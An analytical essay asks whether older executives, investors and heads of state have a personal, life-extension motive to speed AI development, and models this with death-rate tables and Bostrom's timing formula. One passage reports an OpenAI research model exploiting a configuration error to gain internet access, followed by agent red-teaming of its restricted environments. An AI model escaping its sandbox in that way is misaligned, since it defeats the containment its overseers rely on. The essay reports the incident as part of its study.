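# Conflicts of interest when older decision-makers set the pace of AI development

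## Who sets the pace of AI, and why their age might matter

A fairly small number of people decide how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI): the executives of a few companies, the investors who fund those companies, the legislators who write rules for them, and the heads of government who bargain with one another over the technology. Since 2023 a few writers have asked whether the age of these people matters, first on an internet forum and later in academic philosophy.

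AI might soon bring medical treatments that slow or reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Waiting would probably make the second outcome less likely, since engineers would have more time to make the technology safe, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Someone of eighty who waits ten years will more likely than not die before the treatments come, whereas someone of twenty-five will almost certainly still be alive. If AI kills them both tomorrow, the older one loses perhaps nine years and the younger one more than fifty. The older person therefore has more to gain and less to lose from haste, and can rationally accept a gamble that the younger one should refuse. The worry is that such a person might make that decision for everyone. Whether any real leader reasons this way, even half-consciously, is a separate question, and many heads of AI companies are middle-aged.

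### What there is to gain and to lose

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. These two levels are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, though people use both terms loosely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia talked openly about AGI's arrival. So even older decision-makers have reason to think that advanced AI could arrive within their lifetimes.

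Life extension means treatments that slow or reverse ageing and so add many healthy years. A cure for a single disease, by contrast, leaves a very old patient exposed to all the others. No treatment yet reverses ageing in people, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects superintelligence to make such treatments realistic. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and returning clogged arteries to a youthful state. The reasoning is that much of medical research consists of thinking (reading results, forming hypotheses, designing molecules and experiments), and advanced AI would make skilled thinking abundant and lower its price. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases.

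That is still a long way from rejuvenation, and some medical questions cannot be answered by reasoning alone. Researchers have to test drugs in living bodies, and a two-year trial cannot prove that a treatment adds thirty years of life. An eighty-year-old who hopes to benefit needs advanced AI to arrive, go well, and then deliver a working therapy in the time they have left. Each step makes success less likely, though the hope may still be well worth having for somebody with no other prospect of living to 120.

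The possible medical benefits must be weighed against catastrophe risk, the probability that launching advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone. Nobody knows how to measure this risk, and the published figures are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, regard such a catastrophe as almost certain. If they are right, even a very old person gains little by hurrying, because hardly anyone would live to receive the treatments.

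How bad a catastrophe would be also depends on whom one counts. A person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever one chooses, while an impersonal view also counts the generations who may or may not exist as a result. If those generations count, extinction would prevent every life that would have followed, and a few years of delay matter little by comparison. If only the living count, extinction would take the remaining years of some eight billion people who will otherwise die within decades, and delay also has a death toll, since Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day. Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. It compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

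An older leader may sincerely hold the person-affecting view, thinking of other people's parents as much as their own survival. Support for speed is therefore poor evidence of selfishness, since an eighty-year-old with either motive would favor much the same pace. The motives differ in how they bear on the young, because a leader with the person-affecting view, unlike a purely self-interested one, would give weight to the fifty years a twenty-five-year-old has left.

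### Who holds the levers

The pace of AI, meaning how soon companies build and release advanced systems, depends most directly on company executives. They decide when to begin training a model (the long and costly computation that produces it), whether to release it, and whether to stop. For example, after one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September 2026, the company halted training of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

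In August, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic differed on whether to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in part of the company's training and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run of that kind. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this contrast as a public gap between the two companies. But by the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before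 using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

All these delays are short. A six-week delay only slightly reduces even a very old person's chances of survival, so an eighty-year-old executive would be unlikely to fight hard over it for personal reasons. A halt of five or ten years would reduce those chances much more, giving the executive a stronger personal reason to oppose it.

Who can overrule the executives varies from company to company. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is unusually explicit about this. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. It is the only share in its class. Public shareholders split the other 49.9% however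 many shares they buy, and issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic tells public shareholders in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

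The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on the founders, though perhaps a weak one. Its trustees, of whom there can be up to five, elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and the trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

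The founders' controlling share brings them no money, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Measures like these partly separate power over the company from the wish to get rich from it, but they don't address a founder's wish to live longer, which can't be divested.

Investors supply the capital. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has also signed up for $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who may be counting more kinds of contract, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spending on this scale could hardly continue if investors collectively lost their enthusiasm, but a single investor who has already bought in has much less influence. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no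 vote except where the law requires one, and 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as Lichtenberg notes. Investors who want faster development can fund it, but those who want caution can only stay out while others invest.

Legislators could in principle forbid training beyond some level of capability, but the laws they have passed so far are milder. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers how the company assesses and reduces dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such duties take staff and time, but they don't dictate how fast companies develop AI. Companies also resist some of them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X about OpenAI's efforts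 to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

Heads of government, unlike companies, can impose limits on competitors. They can use export policy to decide which countries may buy the specialised chips that training requires, and they could sign treaties with rivals to slow down together. The United States government has shown little interest in such treaties. Axios reported that in September 2026 its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying that China would not join in.

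Many AI executives now similarly say that they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI promised in September to press for international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. The leading laboratories have signed a joint letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not do most of that pacing by itself. There is room for scepticism, and Landymore's report on Altman's call for limits on superintelligence implied that Altman himself was in a position to do something about it.

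A personal stake can change a decision only where the person has some freedom to decide. If competition fixes the pace of AI development, a chief executive's age makes no difference to it. The pauses of 2026 suggest that executives have some freedom to delay development, by weeks or a few months. Governments acting together might be able to delay it by years, and their leaders tend to be older than the people who run AI companies.

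### Where the question came from

On 2 November 2023, a pseudonymous user called "disturbance" posted *Saying the quiet part out loud* on LessWrong, a web forum whose members had discussed both AI risk and immortality for years but seldom treated them as a single choice. The author began by saying they wanted to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last moment that still saves them and those close to them. They called this an "almost-taboo opinion" and had never met anyone else who professed it. Mentioning it at meetups had drawn suspicion or hostility.

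If people would suffer for admitting to the view, many might hold it in secret. The author wondered whether some opponents of a pause were hiding such a motive, perhaps even from themselves, but had no idea how plausible this was. The idea is hard to test because people who conceal a motive say the same things as people who lack it.

The post's author then asked who would disagree with whom. Most people now alive will survive advanced AI together or die of it together, so their interests largely coincide. But the author saw a conflict between age groups, because people with different life expectancies want different amounts of risk. To settle it openly, a society would have to negotiate a cut-off between those who live indefinitely and those who die just before the treatments arrive, and it could hardly compensate the second group. Some of that group might try to speed up development on their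 own. The author thought they might lack the resources to do the research, but this is less clear for an investor or a president than for a retired schoolteacher of the same age.

Several readers disputed the premise. One argued that advanced AI already looked so close that people would improve their own odds more by helping it go well than by hastening it, so self-interest would not favour speed. Another did not want the timing to depend on anyone's life expectancy, including their own, and thought most decent people would give up their lives to prevent extinction. A third doubted that people who say this know what they are agreeing to, because death tends to remain abstract until something like a terminal diagnosis makes it real. If so, the desire for haste might grow late in life by more than the drop in remaining years would suggest, though the commenter's only evidence was observation.

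Bostrom's 2026 working paper models the trade-off between launching advanced AI sooner and waiting to make it safer. The model includes a yearly risk of death before advanced AI, a much lower yearly risk after a successful launch, and a risk of catastrophe that falls as safety work proceeds. The risk of death before advanced AI is far higher for the old than for the young, and the higher it is, the less sense it makes to wait.

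## How much an older person gains from faster AI

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he supposes, the average person alive today has 40 more years. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of dying from ordinary causes at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. If the risk of catastrophe is x, launching therefore gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

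Someone with eight years left would break even at a 99.4% risk. An American aged 82 has roughly that long left, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). Because eight years and forty are both tiny beside 1,400, the older person would accept barely more risk than the average one, and age hardly affects whether a self-interested person would launch.

Age matters much more when the gain is smaller. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which might happen if AI cured many diseases but did not treat ageing itself. The average person, with 40 years left, would then stand to have 60, and should refuse any risk above 33%. The person with eight years left would stand to have 28, and could accept a risk of up to 71%.

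All these figures are break-even points in expected years, which is a crude measure. At 97%, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years counts as much as the certainty of living 40, and few people would accept that trade.

### Why age affects the timing

In practice the choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when the technology may be safer. Suppose that a treatment will arrive on a certain date if AI launches on schedule, and that the launch carries a catastrophe risk of p. Anyone still alive on that date has a probability of 1 − p of getting the treatment. If developers wait one more year, the catastrophe risk falls by some amount r, so the probability of a good outcome rises to 1 − p + r. But each person must now survive an extra year, and someone whose annual death risk at that age is h does so with probability 1 − h. Waiting improves their chance of reaching the treatment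 only if

(1 − h)(1 − p + r) > 1 − p

which rearranges to

r / (1 − p) > h / (1 − h).

If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a person whose annual death risk is 0.4% should want an extra year of safety work if it lowers the catastrophe risk by at least 0.36 percentage points. A person whose annual death risk is 6% should want it only if the catastrophe risk falls by at least 5.7 points, more than half of the total. If the year would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, only the first person should want it.

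Waiting a year can at most eliminate the catastrophe risk, so anyone whose annual death risk is higher than that does better by not waiting, however productive the safety work. If the catastrophe risk is 10%, Americans pass that point at about age 88. Age matters here only through its effect on annual death risk, so a gravely ill person of 50 can have the same incentive as a healthy person of 88.

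Bostrom's own timing formula also counts the ordinary years that people live before the launch. Let the risk start at p₀ and fall at a continuous rate k, and let a successful launch cut the annual death risk from m₀ to m₁. The launch date that gives the most expected years is then

t* = (1/k) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

years from now, or today if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. For someone with 40 years left, m₀ is 1/40 and the best date is a little over nine years away. For someone with eight years left, m₀ is 1/8 and the best date is today. Yet these two people gave almost the same answer to the now-or-never question.

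The formula is weak for comparing ages because it holds each person's death risk constant. It gives someone with 40 years left a 2.5% risk of dying every year, starting with the first. Real death risks start low and rise with age. A 42-year-old American has about 39 years left but a risk of only 0.24% in the coming year, and will not face 2.5% until 74. At a constant 2.5%, 22% of a group of 42-year-olds would die within ten years, compared with 3% at actual American rates. With the actual rates, the same assumptions about AI risk imply a wait of 18 or 19 years for a 42-year-old and about two for an 82-year-old. So Bostrom is right that the interests of age groups diverge, and his simplification probably understates the gap.

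The benefit of waiting may also vary with the stage of development. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers first have a complete system to study, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. This could bring the interests of older and younger people closer together. Someone who will be 90 at the time has about a 3.6% chance of dying in any three months. If a three-month pause lowered the catastrophe risk from 20% to below 17%, even that person would gain from it. A decade of slower progress beforehand would be much worse for them.

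### A worked example with American death rates

Suppose a leader could bring the treatment forward by one year, so that it arrives in ten years instead of eleven, or in 20 instead of 21. The table below uses the 2024 American death rates from Arias and colleagues and assumes a catastrophe risk of 10%. Their yearly figures stop at 100, so the rates above that age come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. "Fall needed" is how many percentage points one more year's wait would have to take off the catastrophe risk to be worthwhile for that person. "Stake" is the person's chance of dying in the year that acceleration would save.

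| Age now | Death risk in 10 years' time | Fall needed | Stake | Death risk in 20 years' time | Fall needed | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.45% | 0.4 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 55 | 1.3% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.6 | 2.1% |
| 65 | 2.8% | 2.6 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 7.7 | 4.1% |
| 80 | 14% | more than 10 | 6.0% | 34% | more than 10 | 1.2% |
| 90 | 34% | more than 10 | 2.8% | 60% | more than 10 | 0.01% |

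The reduction in catastrophe risk needed to make waiting worthwhile rises steadily with age. By 80 it exceeds the entire risk, so no safety progress could make waiting worthwhile for someone who cares only about reaching the treatment.

The stake follows a different pattern, because a person benefits from the saved year only if they live to reach it. An 80-year-old has a 44% chance of surviving ten years and, if they do, a 14% chance of dying in the eleventh. The product is a stake of 6.0%, which is higher than the 4.6% chance that an average 80-year-old dies in the coming year. A 90-year-old would face a much higher risk of death in ten years' time but has only an 8% chance of living that long, so the stake is 2.8%. If the treatment is 20 years away, a 90-year-old has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of living to see it and would gain almost nothing from a year's acceleration.

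The stake is largest at age 89 if the treatment is five years away, at 81 (6.1%) if it is ten years away, and at 69 (4.6%) if it is 20 years away. In each case, the people with the most to gain would be around 90 when the treatment arrived. A leader in their late sixties who expects slow progress may therefore have a stronger personal reason to hurry than an 85-year-old leader who expects the same.

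A person has to weigh their stake in faster AI against the extra risk of catastrophe that comes with haste. Suppose that the treatment is ten years away and that another year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Skipping that year would raise the 80-year-old's overall chance of reaching the treatment by 5.1 percentage points and the 65-year-old's by 1.3. The 55-year-old's chance would barely change. The 42-year-old's would fall by 0.6 points, so the 42-year-old should prefer to wait.

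These figures also assume that the treatment follows a safe launch. If there is only a 50% chance of this, every stake in the table halves. The fall needed stays the same, because the doubt applies equally to launching early and launching late. Scepticism about rejuvenation therefore weakens an older person's motive for haste but does not reverse it. A six-week delay, like Anthropic's, would lower the 80-year-old's chances by about 0.7 percentage points at most.

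### Slow medicine and long-lived leaders

In Bostrom's basic models, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds, though he notes elsewhere in the paper that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach large numbers of people.

The timing rule already allows for such a lag, since h is the death risk at the age when the treatment arrives, not when AI launches. But the lag changes who has the most at stake. If AI comes in ten years and the treatment ten years after that, the 80-year-old's stake drops from 6.0% to 1.2%, and the 65-year-old's rises from 2.3% to 4.1% (right half of the table).

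The gain also depends on whether the treatment reverses ageing or only halts it. Halting it would keep a person's annual risk of death at its current level. At 65 that risk is 1.3%, which would give about 78 more years on average instead of 20. An 80-year-old would get about 21 years instead of nine, and a 90-year-old not quite seven instead of just under five. Someone who is 80 today and has to wait ten years would therefore gain only about two years from a treatment that halted ageing. The very old would need full rejuvenation to gain much more, and that is likely to be harder and may well come later.

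Leaders also tend to live longer than the people they lead. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) followed 57,561 politicians in 11 rich countries from the date of their election. It compared the number of deaths in each country with the number that national life tables predicted for people of the same age and sex. In the most recent years, American politicians died at 56% of the general population's rate and Italian politicians at 45%. Swiss politicians had the smallest advantage, dying at 84% of the general population's rate. The gap in life expectancy at age 45 between American politicians and other Americans peaked at 7.8 years. The researchers learned of many deaths through news reports and may have missed some, which would make politicians seem to live longer than they do, but the trends held when the follow-up period was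 shortened.

Money has a similar effect. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, which covers almost 9.4 million people, finds that life expectancy at 40 rises with income and that the slope has steepened since the 1960s. *Social differences in mortality and life expectancy in Germany* finds that men over 50 with the lowest incomes have 1.9 times the death risk of those with the highest, and that for women the ratio is 1.5.

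Suppose a leader has 56% of the average death risk at every age. With treatment ten years away, an 80-year-old's stake falls from 6.0% to 5.0%, and a 65-year-old's from 2.3% to 1.4%. With treatment 20 years away, the 80-year-old's stake rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, because a healthier person is more likely to live long enough to benefit. The age at which the stake is largest moves from 81 to about 85 for the shorter wait and from 69 to about 73 for the longer one, but the size of that largest stake hardly changes. A politician's health advantage therefore has much the same effect as being a few years younger. The true shift is probably smaller, since the gap between rich and poor in the German data is narrower after 50 than before, and may narrow further by 90.

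How much an older person gains from faster AI depends on their comfort as well as their health. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than those who are satisfied and secure, because they have less to lose. A rich and powerful 80-year-old is old but not poor or miserable, and probably enjoys life more than most people of that age.

### Patience and appetite for risk

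The comparison so far has given a year of life in the 2400s the same value as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate, the annual percentage by which a future benefit loses value. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice then drops from 97% to 44% for the average person, and from 99.4% to 80% for the person with eight years left. Discounting therefore turns a small difference between ages over whether to launch at all into a large one.

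People's actual discount rates may be much higher than 3%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments that puts adults' average rate at about 33% a year, though with enormous uncertainty. The review also finds that people are even less patient about health than about money. At 33%, the break-even risk would be roughly 7% for the average person and 27% for someone with eight years left. These rates come from choices about modest rewards, and it isn't clear that they apply to one's own survival.

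Discounting also affects timing. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years for the person with 40 years left and none for the person with eight. A 3% discount rate lengthens the first wait to about eleven years and the second to about five months. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch would be far better than life now, since an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

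People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even if they were also given $10,000. He models this aversion by making each additional year of life add less value than the one before, using a curve from health economics research. Combined with the 3% discount rate, his middle setting lowers the break-even risk to about 35% for the average person and 70% for the one with eight years left, so a large gap between them remains.

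Old people may value their remaining time more than such numbers suggest. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less. An older leader might therefore be less willing to gamble with eight fairly certain years. But the same attachment to life would also make a treatment more attractive, and the researchers did not ask about risky bets on a much longer life.

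### Children, grandchildren and other motives

An old person with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than self-interest would suggest. Bostrom points out that younger people with ageing parents may likewise want an earlier launch than they would choose for themselves. He guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Concern for grandchildren pulls an older person in office towards delay, while concern for parents pulls younger people towards haste. These effects may cancel across a whole population, but they don't cancel for the older person in office. Both bring the age groups closer together and so reduce the incentive that age creates.

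How much concern for children and grandchildren reduces an older person's gain from haste depends on how far a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the treatment is ten years away and skipping a year of safety work leaves that risk at 10% instead of 9%. Skipping the year raises an 80-year-old's chance of reaching the treatment by 5.1 percentage points and lowers a 25-year-old grandchild's by 0.8. Waiting would become the better choice only if the grandparent had about six such grandchildren and cared about each as much as about themselves. If the year of safety work would instead cut the risk to 7%, two grandchildren would be enough. Children in their mid-fifties make little difference in the first case, since skipping the year would barely change their chances.

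Growiec and Prettner approach the same question with an economic model of impatience. In each period, people in the model face an individual risk of dying, m, and a risk of human extinction, M. A selfish person treats the two risks alike and discounts the next period by a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). If a person values descendants' lives as much as their own and births replace deaths, m drops out because when one family member dies, others are still there to enjoy the future. The factor is then 1 − M, since extinction would kill the descendants too.

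The model assumes everyone faces the same death risk, m, at every age, but putting in the risks for different ages shows how altruism would change people's patience. With an extinction risk of 1% a year, a selfish 80-year-old would discount the future by about 5.6% a year and a selfish 25-year-old by 1.1%. If both cared fully about their descendants, both would discount it by 1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" perspective, which values descendants only for the genes they carry. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so replacing each death with one birth only partly offsets the loss, and an older person would still be somewhat more impatient than a younger one. Most grandparents presumably fall somewhere between full selfishness and full altruism.

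The paradox in the paper's title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for measures that would prevent it. This would apply to the young as well as the old. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception where people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, would lower the risk. That exception covers much of the argument about pace, since people who want to slow down generally think it would help. The model is also purely theoretical, and gives no evidence of how impatient actual leaders are.

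A person's stated views may be quite different from their interests, even if the arithmetic gets those interests right. Bostrom lists several reasons in a footnote. Age groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. Under the timing rule, an 80-year-old who puts the catastrophe risk at 60% and believes that a few years' work would nearly eliminate it has good reason to wait. Some people care about generations not yet born, some misjudge their own interests, and some adjust what they say to avoid disapproval. People may also want speed for personal reasons unrelated to survival, such as profit, glory and influence, which can tempt younger decision-makers as easily as older ones.

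## What is known about the ages, investments and motives of those in charge

The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly too young to gain much from rushing AI development. The seven chief executives in the table below have an average age of about 50, and those of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are in their early forties. Some of the investors and politicians around them are considerably older.

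| Person | Position | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 41 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | 42 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 42 or 43 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | 50 |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 55 |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 59 |
| Jeff Bezos | Founder of Amazon, investor | 62 |
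| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | 63 |
| Masayoshi Son | Chief executive, SoftBank | 69 |
| Xi Jinping | President of China | 73 |
| Donald Trump | President of the United States | 80 |
| Larry Ellison | Founder of Oracle, investor | 82 |

An 80-year-old such as Trump has a 6% chance of dying between ten and eleven years from now, compared with 1.2% for Musk, who is 55, and 0.4% for a 42-year-old. Trump would therefore have roughly fifteen times as much at stake as the 42-year-old if a treatment came in ten years instead of eleven. If the treatment were 20 years away, Musk would have more at stake than Trump.

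If Altman, Zuckerberg and Amodei cared only about their own survival, they should welcome another year of safety work if it cut a 10% risk of catastrophe by even half a percentage point. A healthy chief executive of their age who wants to hurry must have a reason other than survival, or think that the extra safety work would achieve almost nothing.

Some of the middle-aged people now leading AI companies might still be in charge in their late sixties if advanced AI took another 25 years, though few people in the industry expect it to take that long. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders can keep their controlling share for as long as at least three of them remain. Hassabis, by contrast, answers to Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both 53, hold a majority of the votes.

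### The investors

The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counts 3,302 billionaires in its latest yearly report on the very rich. It classes 440 of them as "moonshot billionaires", who put a lot of money and time into ambitious ventures that may well fail. Together they hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of it.

The 440 are younger on average than other billionaires, though they would probably be older if nearness to death drove rich people to such bets. *‘Some of today’s billionaires seemingly want to live forever’* (Gioino, 2026) gives their average age as 58, against 66 for all billionaires, which implies about 67 for everyone outside the group. This is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis. People who got rich from new technology tend to be younger than people who inherited a fortune or spent decades building one, and many of the 440 would presumably be in AI whatever their age.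 The group could also include a fair number of eighty-year-olds and still average 58.

UBS also surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients, and nearly three-quarters of them plan to put more into moonshots over the next 15 years. Their most common reasons were creating long-term value, supporting breakthrough innovation, leaving a lasting impact for future generations, and tackling big social or environmental problems. Living longer themselves was not among these, but few people would probably tell their bank that they fear dying. The clients are clearly thinking about longevity, since they ranked longevity and biotechnology third, behind AI and robotics, among the fields they expect to do most for wealth and society over that period.

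The three investors in the table are all older than the average moonshot billionaire. Son is 69, the age at which getting a treatment sooner is worth most if it is about 20 years away. For a treatment ten years away, that age is 81, and Ellison is 82. Both also have some influence over the pace of AI. Son's company had committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI by mid-2025, and Ellison's company, Oracle, builds data centres for it. Bezos is younger, but Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest backers, and in 2025 he became joint head of a new AI company, Project Prometheus. All three could also make a great deal of money from AI, so their spending on it is little evidence that they are motivated by concern about ageing.

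### Money for longer life

Someone who invests in longevity research takes the prospect of longer life seriously and may want it for themselves, but the investment does not show that they want AI to arrive sooner.

Altman is the clearest case among the company chiefs. Gioino notes that he put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He was 37 when the investment became public, so old age can hardly explain it. He also put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company. This suggests that he likes ambitious technology in general, including longevity research.

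Earlier, at 32, Altman had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could one day upload their minds to a computer. Joining the list suggests a more personal interest in outliving his body than investing does. But someone who trusts preservation has less need to hurry, because a preserved brain can wait for the technology. Success at Retro would also make its backers more patient, because they would be less likely to die in the next ten or twenty years and so would lose less by waiting for AI to become safer.

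Bezos reportedly invested in Altos Labs, which studies cellular rejuvenation, the attempt to return old cells to a younger state. His reasons can only be guessed at. Page and Brin were both 40 in 2013, when Google set up Calico, a company that researches ageing.

Ellison's interest goes back furthest. He told his biographer Mike Wilson in the 1990s that death "has never made any sense to me", and his medical foundation spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the biology of ageing. In 2013, when he was 69, the foundation stopped making new grants in the field. One would not expect this of a man growing more desperate for a treatment, although he may have decided that the research was getting nowhere. Speaking at the White House about AI and medicine in January 2025, he gave the example of a cancer vaccine designed for an individual patient.

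The title of Gioino's article comes from Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. He thinks research into doubling life expectancy is easy to fund because some billionaires seem to want to live forever and can afford to lose what they put in. Mokyr may well be right, but he was guessing at their motives and talking about longevity research, not AI. Most of the investors named here also took up the subject in their thirties, forties or fifties. A person of that age who hopes to live for centuries has good reason to be careful with AI, since it might kill them.

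### Trump, Xi and Putin

In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Xi said that people used to think 70 was old, but that now a person of 70 is still a child. Putin, through his interpreter, talked about repeated organ transplants that would make people younger and younger, and perhaps even immortal. Xi replied that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century.

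The exchange was only small talk, but it shows that Putin and Xi, both in their seventies, had thought about living much longer. Neither mentioned AI in the part that the microphone caught. Putin's hopes rested on transplants, and someone who expects transplants to keep him alive has less reason to risk everything on AI. Connecting the conversation with China's or Russia's AI policy would require further evidence, such as an order to speed up AI research for medical reasons.

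Trump appears to fit the hypothesis better. He is 80, and his administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI and rejects a pause, citing rivalry with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is 64, told reporters in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. Trump's age may have influenced his policy, but Vice President JD Vance, who is 42, was just as keen on speed in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

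Joe Biden does not fit the hypothesis well. In October 2023, aged 80, he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The order would not have slowed AI development much, so Biden gave up little by signing it, but it favoured caution at an age when self-interest should favour speed.

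### What leaders say about their own reasons

Amodei has given the most personal account of why he is in a hurry. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, when Amodei was in his early twenties. Within four years, according to Big Technology (2025), a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases of the disease, which had previously killed half its patients. Jade Wang, an ex-girlfriend, said the timing of that cure made the difference between his father most likely dying and most likely living. Amodei left theoretical physics for biology, found its problems "beyond human scale", and came to see AI as the only tool that might cope with them.

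In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he survived an early-stage cancer and feels the urgency personally, and he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His experience might make someone reckless, yet he asks the industry to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He also has some idea of what he might gain himself, since his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

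Amodei's urgency comes from his father's death rather than his own age. His example is evidence against the idea that anyone with a personal reason to want cures will push for speed. It is weaker evidence against the idea that age matters, because a man in his early forties who hopes to live to 150 has a personal interest in being careful.

Amodei also has a large financial interest in Anthropic's growth. ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders expected to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion after the company's shares went on sale in November. The shares then opened well above the expected price. Even if the founders give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, each would be left with more than $3 billion. A selfish motive at Anthropic is more likely to come from this money than from a 0.4% chance of dying in a particular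 year. Amodei has called for "more people willing to go against their interest", in an interview described in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025).

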